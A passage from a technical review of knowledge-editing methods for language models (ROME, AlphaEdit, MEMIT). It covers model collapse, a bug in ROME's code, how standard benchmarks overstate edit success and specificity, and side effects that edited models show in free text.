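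Gu and colleagues attribute the decline to excessive changes to the weights. One ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changed 20% of the entries in the edited matrix by more than 7.7% of their value, and fifteen edits changed 73% of them by that much. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of an update's entries with the largest relative change and sets the rest to zero. RECT preserved over 94% of edit success and more of the model's ability on most tasks, but they did not establish whether it works for larger numbers of edits.

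In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) followed sequences of up to 1,000 CounterFact edits and found two phases. At first ROME stored nearly every new fact, but the Neighborhood Score fell steadily and the model gradually forgot earlier edits, though much more slowly than with constrained fine-tuning. Then, somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, a single "disabling edit" made the model lose almost all earlier edits, fail at ordinary language tasks and stop taking new edits reliably. Disabling edits changed the edited layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal ones.

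A single edit can also disable a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied each of CounterFact's 21,919 edits separately to an unedited model and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. A single ROME edit caused collapse in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. The worst case raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68 to about 180,000 and left its accuracy on a multiple-choice test close to chance.

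The usual specificity test can miss even severe damage. After an edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score but a perplexity above 6,000. On ordinary facts, by contrast, ROME did the least damage of the four methods that Yang and colleagues tried on Llama 2. After 107 sequential edits with ROME, the model's perplexity rose from 37.3 to 37.5, while constrained fine-tuning raised it to about 2,200 and MEND to about 45,000.

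### An error in the code

Most of the collapse cases for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a single common word as their subject, at the very start of the prompt. The reason turned out to lie in ROME's published code. The formula uses the averaged key, k, throughout. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, discovered that the code in some places used k°, the key from the prompt without any prefix:

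Λ = (v − Wk°) / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

The denominator is now the overlap between two different vectors. When they have little in common it approaches zero, and the update becomes enormous.

In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same error and measured its effect. In GPT-2 XL the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that caused collapse, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two. They also explained that the subject's position matters because the first token of a text has no earlier tokens to draw on, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its vector is very different from that of the same word later in a text. A special token at the start of every text protects Llama models, which collapsed on the same edits when Yang and colleagues removed it. The 21 cases that break Llama 2 despite this token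 have subjects ending in a full stop, and nobody has explained them.

Using the same key throughout each edit cut the highest perplexity among GPT-2 XL's collapse cases from about 26,000 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69. But only 5% of these edits then succeeded in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J, because a test prompt that starts with the subject produces a key unlike the one used in the edit. Adding random text before the prompt raised success to 100% in both models, though the edits still mostly failed on paraphrased prompts.

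The correction matters more for long sequences of edits. Gupta and colleagues found that after 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, edit success was 97.9% with the corrected code and 62.4% with the original. But the Neighborhood Score improved only from 52.1 to 59.5, compared with 83.0 for the unedited model. The programming error therefore largely explains the sudden collapse but not the gradual loss of specificity, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines after many edits. Holmov and colleagues found that average perplexity rose after single edits to GPT-2 XL but not to Llama 3.2. The error may explain part of that rise, since a few collapsed models can greatly raise an average.

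### Keeping edits away from stored keys

The best-known attempt to stop the gradual damage is AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AlphaEdit*. Where ROME's C⁻¹ only discourages changes along heavily used directions, AlphaEdit rules them out. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. AlphaEdit splits the space of keys into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that shows how heavily the columns of K₀ use it, and keeps only those with an eigenvalue below 0.01. A projection matrix P removes everything else from the update Δ, so that

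(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer's output for the stored keys stays the same. Within this restriction, AlphaEdit looks for the update that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and values of the new edits, and Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits. The three terms store the new facts, protect the earlier edits and keep the update small.

For example, suppose keys have two coordinates and all the stored keys lie along the first. P then lets the update act only on the second. To give a new key (0.6, 0.8) its full shift, the update multiplies the second coordinate by 1.25 (ignoring the term that keeps the update small). A stored key such as (1, 0) receives none of the shift, but a key outside the sample, such as (0.8, 0.6), receives 75% of it.

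The guarantee thus covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice. It also does not protect other facts about the edited subject, which share its key and are damaged most in the experiments by Takahashi and colleagues.

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit by making 2,000 edits to each model in batches of 100. In Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of the edits succeeded, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The model's scores on six language tasks held steady through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit but fell towards zero by about 2,000 with other methods. The comparison with ROME may be unfair, because ROME's edit success on GPT-J was only 57.5%. That resembles the result of the faulty ROME code rather than the 97.9% that the corrected code achieved after many more edits.

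Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the results for 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. Edit success, in percent, developed as follows:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

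A model choosing at random between the old and the new object would score about 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the edits use up the free directions, but they cannot explain GPT-J's recovery and do not rule out an error in the evaluation. Accumulating damage should not reverse after 5,000 more edits, so the figures for 5,000 edits, which are almost the same in all four models, are also somewhat suspect.

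The results on other tasks are easier to believe because Suresh and Hariharan measured them after every 1,000 edits. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming stayed steady until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply.

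AlphaEdit also doesn't work well in every model. After 2,000 edits, its success rate was 99.8% in Qwen2.5 3B but 45% in Gemma 2 2B, perhaps because Gemma rescales the output of its feed-forward layers before adding it to the vector. Phi-3 scored 49%, but it had already scored 46% before any edits, so the measurement may be faulty.

AlphaEdit's scores matched the published ones after 2,000 edits, but even then the edited models wrote incoherent text. A faulty text-generation function was part of the problem. Replacing it largely fixed the unedited models' output, but the edited models remained incoherent, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the cause was another bug or the editing itself.

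## Do the standard scores overstate edit quality?

AlphaEdit could match its published scores and still leave models writing incoherent text, so the scores evidently miss something. Critics argue that the usual tests overstate both how often edits succeed and how much an edit leaves unchanged, though the evidence for the first claim is stronger.

### Edit success in ordinary question answering

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested editing for its advertised purpose of correcting a model's mistakes. Their QAEdit benchmark contains 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets. They took the questions that a model got wrong, edited in the right answer for one question at a time, and asked again. Llama 2 7B then answered an average of 38.5% of the questions correctly across six editing methods. The test that editing papers normally use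 gives a success rate of about 96%.

Harder questions explain little of this gap, because switching to the stricter test also lowered average success on the older benchmarks, from 96% to 44% on zsRE and from 97% to 56% on CounterFact. ROME with the corrected code did better than most methods. In Llama 3 8B, it reached 69% on QAEdit and 88% on CounterFact.

The usual test differs from ordinary question answering in four ways. It repeats the exact prompt from the edit, without surrounding instructions. It uses teacher forcing, meaning the program supplies the correct earlier tokens regardless of what the model would have written. It cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. It also gives credit for each matching token, whereas Yang and colleagues had another language model judge the whole answer.

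Teacher forcing can give an edited model credit for an answer it would not have produced. For example, the answer to a QAEdit question about the husband of Grete Stern is "Horacio Coppola". If the edited model would write "Hans Müller" on its own, the scoring program marks the first token wrong, inserts "Horacio" and checks the next prediction. "Coppola" is now easy to predict, so the model scores 50%, counting each name as one token.

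Yang and colleagues tested the four differences on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are success rates in percent. FT-M is a version of constrained fine-tuning that trains on every token of the answer, and GRACE stores its edits in a lookup table outside the model's weights.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
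|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| No teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Judge instead of token matching | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

Dropping teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by about 8 points, and letting the model decide when to stop lowers it by almost 23, although the size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. Edited models often give the right answer and then keep generating text. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and others added something false or irrelevant. The judge is instructed to mark a repeated answer as incorrect. Part of the gap therefore comes from models that produce the new fact but cannot stop, which is a nuisance for users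 but different from failing to learn the fact. Models without training in conversation often ramble even without editing, so editing may not cause all of this.

After 1,000 sequential edits, success on QAEdit under the stricter test averaged only 9.3% across methods and models. FT-M scored 40.5%, while ROME scored 0.1% in all three models. ROME's collapse was also visible on the usual test, where it scored only 3% to 11%, but that test overstated WISE's success in Llama 2, at 80% compared with 20% on the stricter test. Gupta and colleagues found much higher success for corrected ROME after 5,000 edits, but they used a different model, GPT-J, and CounterFact's original measure, which is even less strict than the usual test.

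The same experiments give little evidence that the standard scores overstate specificity after single edits. On QAEdit's unrelated questions, ROME scored 98% to 99% on the usual test and 92% to 96% on the stricter one. On CounterFact, it scored 84.5% to 93.9% on the stricter test. The clearest exception was FT-M in Llama 3, which scored 61% on QAEdit and 14% on CounterFact. The QAEdit scores are weak evidence of specificity, however, because Yang and colleagues drew the unrelated questions at random from zsRE, and such questions revealed almost no damage in the tests by Meng and colleagues. After 1,000 sequential edits, ROME's specificity on the stricter test was below 3% in every model.

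### Specificity scores that rely on a fixed answer

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, object to measuring specificity against an answer from a dataset. They first argue that the model may not have given that answer even before the edit. When they put 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions to an unedited, instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, its answers agreed with the dataset's on only 33%. Even among those answers, the wording matched exactly 0.5% of the time. For example, a model that answers "MIT" fails if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

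A second defect is that a model can complete some answers easily without knowing the fact. Teacher forcing gives the model the correct earlier tokens, so after "Massachusetts" it is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question. On the zsRE questions that Llama 3 got wrong, it still predicted 37.6% of the answer's tokens, compared with 40.6% on those it got right. The Neighborhood Score has a similar weakness, since the model still scored 81.2% on CounterFact questions where its own answer disagreed with the dataset.

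The third defect is that each question or token is scored only as a pass or a fail, so even a large drop in the right answer's probability may not change the score.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the same model before the edit. One of their measures is the KL divergence between next-token distributions, which CounterFact+ had already used. The other is easier to read as a percentage:

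Top-k overlap = (number of tokens among the k likeliest both before and after the edit) / k

Suppose the five most likely next tokens were "Paris", "the", "France", "a" and "central", and an edit replaces "central" in this list with "Rome". The overlap for k = 5 is 80%, even if "Rome" is now the most likely token. With k = 1, the measure is the share of questions on which the most likely token stays the same.

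To compare the old and new measures, they varied how strongly MEMIT protects other facts. MEMIT looks for the weight change Δ that minimises

Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum is over the new facts, with keys kᵢ and target values mᵢ, and the second is over the keys kⱼ of facts to preserve. A larger λ penalises changes to those facts more heavily, and the usual setting is 15,000. Liu and colleagues inserted 2,000 CounterFact edits into Llama 3 8B in one batch at each of five settings. All columns except the first and last are in percent.

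| λ | Neighborhood Score | Same likeliest token | Top-10 overlap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 93.7 | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 83.2 | 0.127 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 0.539 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 70.8 | 0.552 |

As the penalty weight λ fell by a factor of 10,000, the Neighborhood Score fell steadily but by only 2.6 points, while agreement on the most likely token fell by 21.3 points. On zsRE, the standard score, which is the share of answer tokens predicted correctly, rose from 38.5% before editing to 42.9% with the weakest penalty, even though the most likely token was then unchanged on only 29.4% of questions.

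The Neighborhood Score performs worse in some models than in others, though. Over the same range of penalties, it fell from 85.5 to 68.5 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 77.8 to 68.4 in GPT-2 XL. The criticism therefore applies less strongly to the early ROME results, many of which come from GPT-2 XL.

The new measures have the opposite fault, because they count any change as harm. The zsRE result may be an example. Unedited Llama 3 gave the dataset's exact answer only 0.2% of the time, perhaps because it replies in full sentences, and this rose to about 5% after editing. If 2,000 short answers taught the model to reply with just a name, its first token would change on many questions without any loss of knowledge. Both measures also use only the first token, so they miss errors later in an answer, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

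Penalty strength is also an imperfect standard for comparison. The penalty limits changes to the outputs of the edited layers, so a measure of any change in the model's predictions will track it more closely than a measure of right and wrong answers. The experiment shows that the Neighborhood Score misses a lot of change in Llama 3, but it doesn't show how much of that change is damage.

The choice of measure can affect which method looks better. After 2,000 edits in one batch, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had almost the same Neighborhood Score (87.7 and 87.2), but their KL divergences were 0.43 and 0.63. AlphaEdit thus disturbed other predictions more, though it is designed to protect them. However, it was built for edits that arrive in a long series of batches, and Fang and colleagues found it far ahead of MEMIT in that setting.

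Liu and colleagues also ranked ten methods on CounterFact and on zsRE and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.10 for the old specificity scores and 0.82 for the new measures. The contrast is somewhat unfair because one of the two old figures (−0.09) compares the Neighborhood Score on CounterFact with token accuracy on zsRE, and different scores may well produce different rankings. But the other old figure, which uses exact-match accuracy on both datasets, was still only 0.28.

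A method whose edits fail can also score well on the new measures, as MEND did on the Neighborhood Score. WISE left the most likely token unchanged on 97.7% of the CounterFact questions, by far the best of the ten methods, but only 18.0% of its edits succeeded. In the single-edit tests by Yang and colleagues, the gap was even wider for GRACE, which scored 100% for specificity but below 4% for success under the stricter test.

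### What changes in free text

None of these scores shows how an edited model's writing differs from the original's. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked for such differences without specifying them in advance. They used ROME to make ten sequential zsRE-style edits to Llama 3 8B. The edits went well by the usual measures, with 98.3% success on the edit prompts and paraphrases and 80.3% specificity.

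They then gave the original and edited models the same prompts. One set covers 135 personality traits and attitudes with statements such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect", and the models responded to each statement in their own words. For each trait, a language model read twenty responses from each model and proposed a difference between the two models. A second language model read new responses one at a time and used the proposed difference to rate which model had probably written each. A proposed difference counted as validated if these ratings separated the models better than chance, after a correction for the large number of tests.

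When the models only had to answer yes or no to the statements, the edits changed the probabilities by about 1.5 percentage points on average. In free text, Pope and colleagues validated an average of 41 of the 135 proposed differences over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12. On a second collection of sentence openings, taken from Wikipedia, they validated 37 of 50.

The edited model often changed the subject to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. It also tended to respond to the personality statements with rating scales and diagnostic labels, like those in a psychological questionnaire. One of the ten edits had changed someone's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the Albanian material looks like leakage from that edit. The Belarusian material is harder to explain because none of the edits mentions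 Belarus, although one inserts Tajikistan, another former Soviet republic.

Most of the differences on the personality statements were slight. For a validated difference, the ratings of one response from each model put the two in the right order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of validated differences also depended on the judge. Averaged over all three prompt collections, the main judge validated 29, while two alternative judges validated only 14 and 17. However, when Pope and colleagues applied the procedure to a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, it validated no differences on the personality statements.

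The broader themes are less well supported than the individual differences. A language model wrote them to summarize the validated descriptions, many of which combine several claims, and nobody tested the themes. One theme is a greater willingness to justify harm or deception, which would be serious if confirmed. The study also used only one edited model, so it can't show whether ten other edits would have had similar effects.

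### The case for the methods, and current practice

Developers of editing methods do not rely on benchmark scores alone. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee avoids the problem of fixed answers because its standard is the layer's output before the edit. *MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this guarantee. Developers also test edited models on general tasks such as summarization, where serious damage should show up regardless of the specificity score.

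But Liang and colleagues themselves found AlphaEdit's guarantee insufficient when edits come from different kinds of task. Protecting the keys of several tasks at once can leave few free directions for new edits. Their tests on Llama 3 8B covered five tasks, including factual questions and sentiment classification. AlphaEdit retained 30% to 55% of its zsRE edits, depending on the order of the tasks, while their own method retained up to 88%.

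Their evaluation also shows that answer-based scores are still used in late 2026. They measure specificity on zsRE as the share of unrelated questions on which the model's top prediction matches a reference answer, and their best result is 63.2%. Their definition does not make clear whether the reference answer comes from the dataset or from the unedited model. The main results also omit the unedited model's score, so readers cannot tell how much damage 63.2% represents. The column they label "Specificity" actually reports edit success.

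In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) also count an edit as successful when the new answer is the model's top prediction, and they used the default settings of a popular editing toolkit. But they did the research in 2024, so it is weak evidence of current practice.

Researchers in the related field of removing memorised text use stricter tests. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) first used teacher forcing to find 6,831 candidate passages that OLMo 7B might have memorised. Only 634 passed when the model had to generate the passages by itself. The second test also required a closer match, so teacher forcing does not account for the whole difference. To check for side effects, they measured KL divergence on random text, tested other passages that need the same words as the deleted ones, and ran general benchmarks.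 They also repeated some of the tests as up to 100 edits accumulated in the same model.
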